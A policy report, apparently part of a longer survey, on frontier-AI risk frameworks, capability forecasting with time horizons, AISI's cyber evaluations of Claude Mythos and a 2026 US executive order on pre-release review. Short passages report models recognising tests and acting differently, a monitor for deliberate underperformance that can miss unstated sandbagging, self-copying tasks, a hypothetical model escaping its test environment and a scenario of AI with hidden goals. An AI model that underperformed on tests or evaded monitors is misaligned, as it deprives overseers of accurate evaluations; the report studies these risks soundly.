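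*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes the most demanding procedure, which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first states how much risk it will tolerate, preferably as the probability of a given amount of harm. It then translates this tolerance into pairs of measurements. A *key risk indicator* measures danger, for example the model's score on a cyber test. A *key control indicator* measures the strength of a safeguard, for example the share of harmful requests that it blocks. If the risk indicator passes a set level, the control indicator must reach a set level too, chosen to keep the remaining risk within the tolerance. If the company can't make the safeguard strong enough, it should not proceed.

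| | EU Code | NIST guidance | Hiroshima framework | Campos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary public questionnaire | Academic proposal |
| Risks | Four named risks, plus others the company finds | Deliberate misuse | Those the company reports | Those the company identifies and models |
| Limit | Tiers set by the company | Set by the company | None | Numerical tolerance, turned into paired thresholds |
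| Outside check | AI Office and independent evaluators | None required by law | Public reading of the answers | Independent review |

The procedures share a broad outline. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a preliminary consensus among companies and experts that a risk framework should identify risks, set intolerable levels of risk, evaluate the model, include research on safeguards and assign responsibility. The EU Code and the proposal by Campos and colleagues have similar elements for most of these, and NIST's guidance does for several. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers much of the same material but sets no intolerable level of risk.

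These procedures can still lead to opposite decisions about the same model. A model might refuse nearly every harmful request but sometimes break out of its test environment unprompted. Its developer could satisfy NIST's guidance on misuse but have to hold the model back under the Code because of the risk of losing control. Or a company might rate a model's cyber risk as "moderate" and use a filter that stops 90 per cent of dangerous requests. The AI Office might accept the company's reasoning, but under the proposal by Campos and colleagues the model would fail if its cyber score required a filter that stops 99 per cent.

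A developer would breach the Code by releasing a model without looking for outside evaluators, even if the model met every numerical threshold. No model can fail the Hiroshima framework, because a company completes it by answering the questions.

### A worked example

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would cause too much damage through cyberattacks on small businesses. All figures are hypothetical. Criminals now make 200 attacks a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each successful attack costs £1 million on average. The new model would raise attacks to 300 a year and the success rate to 8 per cent. The developer's safeguards would prevent three quarters of the increase in losses, and the government has set a limit of £12 million a year.

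Expected loss is the number of attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average cost:

- Without the model: 200 × 0.05 × £1 million = £10 million
- With the model and no safeguards: 300 × 0.08 × £1 million = £24 million
- Increase: £24 million − £10 million = £14 million
- Increase left after safeguards: £14 million × 0.25 = £3.5 million
- Total with safeguards: £10 million + £3.5 million = £13.5 million

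The total is £1.5 million over the limit, so the developer may not release the model as it stands. To meet the £12 million limit, the safeguards would have to remove at least £12 million of the £14 million increase, or about 86 per cent.

A testing body could supply only part of this calculation:

| Input | Value | How anyone could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year without the model | 200 | Police and industry records, which miss unreported attacks |
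| Success rate without the model | 5% | The same records, which miss failed attacks in particular |
| Average cost of a success | £1 million | Insurance claims and surveys of victims |
| Attacks a year with the model | 300 | A guess about how criminals will behave |
| Success rate with the model | 8% | Partly measurable in an uplift trial, though real targets differ from simulated ones |
| Share of the increase removed by safeguards | 75% | Partly measurable, by finding out how often attackers get past the safeguards |
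| Limit | £12 million | A political choice |

The figure for safeguards is less reliable than it looks. A filter that blocks 75 per cent of harmful requests in testing may prevent less than 75 per cent of the extra losses, because attackers can rephrase a blocked request or switch to another company's model, and the most skilled attackers are probably the best at getting through.

Small changes in the guesses reverse the decision. If the model raised the number of attacks to 225 instead of 300, the total would be exactly £12 million and the developer could release the model. With 220 attacks and a success rate of 6 per cent, the total would be £10.8 million. With 400 attacks, a success rate of 10 per cent and safeguards that remove only half the increase, it would be £25 million. An honest assessor would give the government a range of roughly £11 million to £25 million, which includes the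 £12 million limit.

If the average attack cost £1.2 million, losses without the model would already be £12 million, and no model that helped attackers even slightly could pass. A government might therefore prefer to limit the increase in losses from each model. But ten models that each added £1.5 million would all pass a limit of £2 million per model, and together they would add £15 million.

### Should the limits be numbers?

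The Code allows a company to do this kind of calculation but does not require it. People who favour numerical limits think the Code should require it, because a company eager to sell a model can interpret a word such as "moderate" more loosely, while a figure chosen in advance is harder to reinterpret. Figures also make companies comparable and let a regulator add up risks in pounds or deaths, which is impossible with ratings such as "moderate". Other dangerous industries already use numbers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has long treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industrial activity should normally impose on a member of the public.

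Critics answer that nuclear engineers know far more about how pumps and valves fail than anyone knows about how criminals will use next year's model. In the worked example, the range of plausible answers is wider than the limit. A company that has to produce a figure below £12 million will also be tempted to choose guesses that keep the total under that limit, and the result will look more scientific than it is.

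This is a good reason to distrust a single figure, but a verbal rating is no safer to rely on. A company that calls the risk "moderate" has also guessed how many attacks there will be and how well its safeguards will work, but it has not had to write those guesses down. If it did, a testing body or a rival expert could dispute each one. Publishing a range would remove much of the false precision, and the Code's safety margin could then require the company to plan for the worse end of that range.

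Expected loss also doesn't distinguish frequent small harms from rare disasters. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack costing £3.5 billion adds £3.5 million to the expected loss, the same as the increase that remains in the example. Few governments would regard the two as equally bad. They could set separate limits for different sizes of harm, as safety engineers already do when they set a much lower acceptable probability for large accidents than for small ones. But there are no records from which to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened, and this part of the critics' case remains largely unanswered.

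CSET points out that competition may push a company to release a model that exceeds its own risk limit, on the reasoning that a competitor, perhaps a Chinese one, will release something similar anyway. A company that is alone in observing a limit may then lose customers without making anyone safer. CSET wanted CAISI to develop guidance on this. A common limit set by a regulator would remove the pressure between companies in the same market, but it would do little about an open-weight model released elsewhere.

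*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the 2024 paper that warned against relying on compute, suggests a compromise in which companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on those thresholds, which they can test. It also suggests that regulators should eventually decide how much risk is tolerable.

On present evidence, this is the most sensible use of the numbers. In the worked example, if the government accepts the estimates that there will be 300 attacks and that safeguards will remove three quarters of the increase, losses stay within £12 million only if the success rate with the model is 6 per cent or lower. A testing body can run a trial to check, at least roughly, whether attackers with the model succeed more than 6 per cent of the time, whereas it cannot verify a forecast of £13.5 million in losses.

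## Winter 2025–26: How governments forecast what the next models will do

The EU's Code makes each developer forecast when its models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached, and governments need similar forecasts for their own plans. In the winter of 2025–26, official bodies tried to anticipate what the next models would do by extending measured trends, writing scenarios and asking experts.

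### Extending a measured trend

AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025 to "cut through hype and misinformation" (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). AISI staff had tested more than 30 models in two years. They usually ran each task ten times per model, then plotted the best result any model had achieved by each date. The charts show how the frontier moved but don't name models or companies.

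UK AISI found large changes in most areas:

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Cyber tasks for an apprentice | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, late 2025 |
| Cyber tasks for an expert with 10 or more years' experience | No model completed any | One model completed some, 2025 |
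| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Time an AISI expert needed to get past safeguards on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The last row compares only two models, and AISI saw much less progress in safeguards against other kinds of misuse.

The report found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. That trend is easy to extrapolate, but UK AISI warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast".

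That finding uses a measure called a *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI took the method from the testing organisation METR. It has four steps:

1. Testers collect tasks of different lengths and time skilled people doing them, or ask experts to estimate the time.
2. They run the model on every task, usually several times.
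3. They fit a curve to the results. A common choice is p = 1 / (1 + (L/H)ᵏ), where p is the chance of success, L is the task's length in human time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is then the length at which the model succeeds half the time.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses the success rate they care about, such as 50 or 80 per cent.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), gives GPT-5 a horizon of 217 minutes on software tasks at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 26 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures measure how long the tasks take a person, not GPT-5. A model may finish in two minutes a task that takes a person an hour.

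The *doubling time* is how long the horizon takes to double. If it stays constant, the horizon after t months is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is today's horizon and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose a government starts work on a law when the best models have a 1-hour horizon, and the law takes 24 months to come into force:

- With a doubling time of 8 months, the horizon doubles three times and reaches 2³ = 8 hours.
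- With a doubling time of 4 months, it doubles six times and reaches 2⁶ = 64 hours.

If the doubling time is halved, models can do about eight days' work, rather than one day's, by the time the law is in place. This gap widens the longer the law takes.

A minister may prefer to ask when models will reach a particular level. Rearranging the formula gives t = d × log₂(H/H₀). Starting from a horizon of 1 hour, models reach 40 hours, a working week, in about 43 months if the horizon doubles every 8 months, and in about 21 months if it doubles every 4. The law would come into force a year and a half before models reach that level in the first case, and nearly three months after in the second.

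### How the cyber trend changed in six months

AISI estimated the 8-month doubling time in November 2025 and described it as an upper bound, so the real figure could have been shorter. In February 2026 its staff put it at 4.7 months, but they seem to have published this estimate only in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By then, two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends.

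For about three months, officials with access to AISI's internal work could plan with a doubling time of 4.7 months, while everyone else had a figure of 8 months. For the 24-month law, the shorter doubling time gives a horizon of about 34 hours, compared with 8 hours for the longer one.

Part of the drop from 8 to 4.7 is probably due to the different starting dates. The chart behind the first figure goes back to early 2023, while the second figure covers only the period since late 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a similar difference between its results for the long and short periods.

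| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | From early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber | From 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber | From 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, using METR's data | Software | From late 2024 | 4.2 months |

A single trend line starting in 2019 or 2023 averages a slow period with a fast one. The recent period is the better guide if newer training methods caused the acceleration and still have room to improve, but it contains fewer models. When AISI recalculated its February estimate leaving out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is stable by the standards of the field, but it still produces forecasts ranging from 28 to 58 hours for the 24-month law.

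AISI could not use the check to anticipate models that did not exist yet. It calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would complete 80 per cent of cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that time doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about 40 minutes by April 2026. The starting point could be higher, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best cyber model of its time. Even so, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and AISI expected each of them to take an expert at least eight hours.

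AISI did not know in May whether the two models marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Both models also succeeded in its cyber ranges that spring, but AISI does not calculate horizons from ranges, so those results do not settle the question.

### Writing scenarios

A trend doesn't show why it should continue, so people who write scenarios start from its causes, ask how each might change, and describe several futures that could follow.

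Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research, interviewed nine specialists and had a wider expert group review the results. They used evidence up to October 2025. They described four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They found too little evidence to rule out any of the four, and they did not assign probabilities to them.

Progress could slow because of physical limits such as electricity supply. Developers have more than quadrupled the computing power for training frontier models every year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that this growth could continue until 2030, but that a single training run might then need around 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with the about 20 gigawatts that all data centres in the United States use today. Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over more of AI research.

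To make the scenarios concrete, Hobbs and colleagues gave each one a rule for the doubling time. The table applies their rules to the 24-month law, starting from a 1-hour horizon and the 7-month doubling time they used for software:

| Scenario | Rule | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Growth stops after one more doubling | 2 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | About 6 hours |
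| Progress continues | Every doubling takes 7 months | About 11 hours |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | About 16 hours |

All four results are below the 34 hours that AISI's February estimate gives for cyber tasks. So over the first two years, the OECD's fastest scenario is slower than the trend AISI had already measured in the month the paper came out. Software and cyber tasks differ, but AISI's reading of METR's data gives an even shorter doubling time for software, 4.2 months.

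The rule for a stall became outdated just as quickly. Twice GPT-5's horizon is about seven hours, and METR's figure for the best model in February 2026 was 12 hours. Progress could still stop next year at a higher level, which Hobbs and colleagues allow for. But a government that used the stall scenario as its most cautious case for software was already planning for models weaker than the best one that existed.

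Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent in the last rule "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling came 30 per cent faster instead, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027; if each came 3 per cent faster, it would arrive in 2034. They stopped the projections at month-long tasks because they thought the measure means little beyond that.

Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) updated its AI scenarios in June 2026, with help from AISI. For the original set, officials chose five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps this approach but adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty. The other five are AI's capability, who controls and can use the models, security, adoption and global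 cooperation.

The new scenarios follow three paths for capability:

- AI progress slows. AI does software and cyber tasks that would take an experienced person days, but people remain better at open-ended work. In "Slow Burn" security measures contain most of the harm, while in "Open Frontier" strong open-weight models put attackers ahead.
- AI progress continues. AI handles tasks that could take a person a month or longer. In "Augmented Growth" people keep overseeing most of its work, and in "Transformation Economy" AI replaces many of them.
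- AI progress takes off. In "Take-Off" AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task and has hidden goals of its own.

One of the British government's five scenarios in 2023 was "AI Disappoints". The government dropped it from the new set, in which even the lowest capability score represents systems substantially better than those of 2026. The OECD kept a scenario in which progress stalls, though both had read much of the same evidence. The British choice fits the test results better, but it leaves departments without an official scenario in which they spend heavily on a technology that stops improving.

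In its introduction, GO-Science reports that METR's time horizon for software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. An annex to the same document gives a doubling time of about 7 months, but at that rate the horizon would have reached only about 39 minutes after those 23 months. The reported 180-fold rise implies about seven and a half doublings, or one about every three months. The 7-month figure comes from research published in 2025, and a department that used it would have planned for much slower growth than the introduction reports.

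GO-Science warns that METR's tasks are more structured than most real work and says it did not simply extrapolate from them. It deliberately left out estimates of likelihood because it wants departments to test whether a policy would hold up in every scenario. One question it suggests is what would happen if the checks agreed by governments and companies failed, because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses.

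A department may choose only some of the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would become highly capable and used "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". This choice makes sense for finding out where the health service would come under most strain, but it can't show whether the department's plans would waste money if progress slowed.

### Asking experts

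The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the broadest official attempt to collect expert judgment. More than 100 experts contributed to it, led by Yoshua Bengio. They concluded that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. This is close to the OECD's range, but the agreement is weaker evidence because the two sources overlap. The OECD says its paper contributed to the report, and Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Bengio as one of their nine experts.

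The nine mostly expected something between slower progress and continued progress by 2030. Some also thought AI could surpass people by then, while others doubted it would even in several decades. They expected fast gains in mathematics, programming and well-defined computer tasks, and slower gains in robotics, long-term planning and social interaction. All nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

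A minister can learn from such interviews what experts disagree about, but nobody can later measure how accurate the experts were. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American non-profit, asks for numerical forecasts instead. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, regularly surveys several hundred computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry, along with *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions. Many of the panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040, so nobody can check those answers for years.

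Some of FRI's earlier forecasts can already be checked. In a 2022 tournament, it asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the probability at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in the summer of 2025.

Specialists surveyed by FRI also underestimated AI progress in biology, the area where ministers in Seoul had wanted a threshold. Around the start of 2025, most of them expected that AI would match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems only after 2030. When FRI and the research group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already did. In mid-2024, UK AISI had seen a model beat human experts on a different set of troubleshooting questions, developed for the institute's own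 testing. The specialists were therefore partly wrong about what models could already do, and government testers could have improved the forecast by sharing their results with them.

Some experts have overestimated how quickly AI would advance. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. The earliest estimate for artificial general intelligence in the British government's 2023 paper was 2025, but by the end of that year experts had not generally accepted any system as having reached it.

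In these few cases, AI passed well-defined tests sooner than experts expected, but has been slower than they expected to replace people in a job or match them at everything. The OECD's figures suggest a similar difference. The length of task that AI can complete has doubled every 2.5 months for science questions and every 2.9 months for competition mathematics, but only every 20 months for driving on real roads. A government should therefore expect AI to pass tests early, but should not assume that real-world effects will follow as quickly. The delay may be short for cyberattacks, because an attacker needs no employer's approval and can check at once whether an attempt has worked.

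### Too few long tasks

AISI measures its cyber horizon with a set of timed tasks. Only six of them take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Few people had tried the six longest. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, testers can't tell whether its success rate would fall sharply on 20-hour tasks or stay high even on 200-hour ones.

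In February 2026 NIST published guidance that helps to show how serious this is. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate two things that testers often report as one number. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, defines them as follows:

- *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test.
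- *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions from which the test's questions come.

If a model gets the same 70 of a test's 100 questions right every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70 per cent. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because the model might do better or worse on other questions of the same kind. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 61 to 79 per cent. Repeating the same 100 questions will not narrow this interval. For the same reason, NIST found that one model can clearly beat another on a benchmark even though the data do not show that it would do better on similar questions.

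Mythos Preview's benchmark accuracy on AISI's six long tasks was 100 per cent, but to make a forecast, the government needs to know how the model would do on other long tasks. Suppose the six were a random sample and Mythos could solve only 80 per cent of all such tasks. It would still have about a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) of solving all six. Even a model that could solve just 61 per cent of them would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. Repeating each task ten times shows whether the model is consistent, but the sample still contains only six tasks.

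Keller and colleagues propose a *generalized linear mixed model*, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability a and each question has a difficulty b, and the chance p of a correct answer follows from the difference between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b

The evaluator estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full table of results. NIST tried the method on 22 models and three public benchmarks. The scores were similar to those from simple averaging, usually with narrower intervals. The method requires more assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

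NIST's difficulty estimates also matter for time horizons, which rest on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, NIST found only a weak relation between how hard the question writers thought a question was and how hard it was for AI models. METR picked types of task for which the time-horizon assumption largely holds, and AISI acknowledges exceptions in both directions. If the link between human time and AI difficulty is weaker for the real attacks that worry governments, knowing that a model has a 12-hour horizon is little help in predicting which of them it could carry out.

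### Budgets, tools and models that notice the test

AISI lets a model use at most 2.5 million tokens on each task when it calculates horizons. Without this limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that more would still help. The 2.5-million-token limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what a well-funded attacker could achieve. It may also make the trend look too slow, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

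Better supporting software has a similar effect. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions for one model, without changing the model itself, and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the best version of these tools and instructions, the model reached a 25 per cent success rate using about 13 per cent of the tokens it needed with the unimproved version. A developer can also improve a model without giving it a new name. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview that did better than the one it had tested first and became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. A forecast based only on new model releases would miss both kinds of improvement.

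Models may also distort the trend by reacting to the test. UK AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of deliberate underperformance. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models recognised that they were being tested and acted differently. Such a monitor can miss a model that underperforms without writing down its reasons, and in AISI's experiments detection was less accurate on harder tasks. If new models recognise tests more often than old ones and underperform when they do, the measured horizon will level off while the real one keeps growing, and officials could mistake that for the slowdown in their scenarios.

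## April–September 2026: Claude Mythos and the American review before release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it did not plan to make generally available, because it thought the model was too good at breaking into computers. Eight weeks later President Trump, who had revoked Biden's testing rules, signed an order inviting developers to show such models to the government before release.

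### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

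Finding a *vulnerability*, a weakness in code, is a separate skill from developing an *exploit*, the input or program that uses the weakness to crash a system or take control of it. An attacker needs both. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), gives Mythos's skill at developing exploits as a primary reason for its limited release. Mythos could turn a vulnerability into a component of an attack, then combine several components into a complete attack.

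Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first. Eleven organisations joined as launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before other developers built similar models. In the meantime, it planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model. It had also been discussing Mythos with US officials. In October it replaced this arrangement with a programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

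A company that sells AI gains from a reputation for building formidable models, so these claims needed checking. Anthropic had waited to publish until the three flaws it described in most detail were fixed, which let outsiders examine them. For many of the rest, it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the description dates from April or earlier.

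### "The Last Ones"

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73 per cent on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each task covers a single skill, so AISI also tested whether Mythos could carry out a whole attack. It used a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

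Small differences in reliability matter more in long attacks. A model that had to complete all 32 steps without retrying any would need to succeed at about 96 per cent of individual steps to finish three runs in ten, and at about 98 per cent to finish six in ten. Real runs are less strict because a model can retry a failed step, but this effect helps to explain how complete attacks went from impossible to common within months.

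Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May AISI reported on a later version of Mythos and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also reported on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

| Model | Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | Complete runs of "Cooling Tower" |
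|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, reported in April | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version, reported in May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions of Mythos had a 45 per cent chance of finishing each run, chance alone would put the later one ahead by three or more runs about one time in eight. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the improvement is real, because no model had completed that range before.

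The two versions also caused confusion about what AISI had measured. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on 7 April, while the weaker one was an early internal copy. AISI's April figures therefore came from a less capable model than the one already in use outside Anthropic.

AISI concluded from a complete run that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences. Its testers had told the model to attack and placed it inside the network at the start. The network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. In April the model failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so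 the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

The limit of 100 million tokens, on the other hand, made the results too low, because Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit. At Anthropic's prices for participants, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, one full run would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, so a criminal group that expected a ransom could afford many runs.

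### How large the jump was

Some specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch found that some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos, or had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

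The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was more than three and a half times the 2025 level. But Anthropic had just paid for a very large search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, though curl is heavily checked and other AI tools had already scanned it. Epoch thinks the model's main advantages in this work are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

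So the evidence is strongest for exploits, the skill Anthropic gave as its reason for holding the model back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in *The AI Security Landscape* that today's models follow a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump. Epoch's interval makes that hard to accept for exploits. The disagreement matters less to a government than it might seem, because if Mythos was 7 months early, models on the old trend would still have reached its level by about November 2026.

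### From a cancelled signing to a signed order

The Trump administration had objected to duties on developers, but it let CAISI continue testing models under voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May, explains that the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after release, let specialists from other agencies take part, and allow testing in classified environments. Officials can then, for example, use secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work to test a model. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI had now announced agreements with five companies, but not with Meta.

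Mythos led some officials to want a more formal system. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a faction that took the risks of frontier models seriously and reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Others in the administration disagreed about how much protection was needed, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*.

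On 19 May the White House reportedly showed companies a draft order. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the order asked developers to voluntarily submit certain models at least 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's adviser on AI, had called the president that morning. He reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and help China. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order, while OpenAI and Anthropic favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Trump said of the draft, "I really thought that could have been a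 blocker," as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

But days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's own movement had urged him to make testing compulsory.

Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. The text was nearly identical to the draft that Politico had published on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The biggest known change cut the time allowed for review from 90 days to 30. The 30 days is a maximum, whereas the 90 days was a minimum, if SiliconANGLE described the draft correctly.

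### How the review works

The signed text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. A model then goes through these steps:

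1. A developer volunteers. It asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a *covered frontier model*.
2. Officials apply the classified benchmark. They can share their assessment with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
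4. If it is covered, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its secrets and guard against theft.
5. The developer and the government choose *trusted partners*, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
6. The developer releases the model when it likes.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though press accounts, including CBS News's, usually count them back from public release. If a company plans to give its model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, agencies could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. But the order sets no length for the partner stage, so a company could cut it to a few days.

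Thirty days include about 21 working days, and the EU's Code treats 20 as suitable for testing most risks, so the period is long enough for a serious test but too short to fix what the testers find. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement, and many of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. The partner stage therefore matters more for defence than the government's month-long review, and it is the part the order leaves most vague.

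The order borrows the idea of trusted partners from Anthropic's release of Mythos. It adds an earlier stage of government access and gives officials a say in who gets access next. It also makes CISA one of the agencies running the scheme, which should keep it from being left out as it was in the spring, when it still had no access to Mythos weeks after outside companies did. A separate part of the order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check reported software flaws and coordinate repairs.

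The order gives CAISI no stated role, despite its experience of testing models. It mentions CAISI's parent body, NIST, only among those consulted on the design, and not among those the NSA director must consult about a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian one. The NSA knows far more about real attacks than NIST does, but it publishes much less. The administration halted CAISI's own reports in June. This was a pause while officials put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

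### What the order leaves out

The government can't use the order to require developers to submit models or add safeguards, to delay a release, or to fine a company that ignores its findings. Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order also sets no standard that a model must meet before release. A model that crosses the threshold becomes eligible for early access by agencies and partners, and the developer may then release it unchanged.

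However, Section 3(c) restricts only what officials can do under the scheme. They keep their powers under other laws, and the administration used some of these in 2026 to place export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

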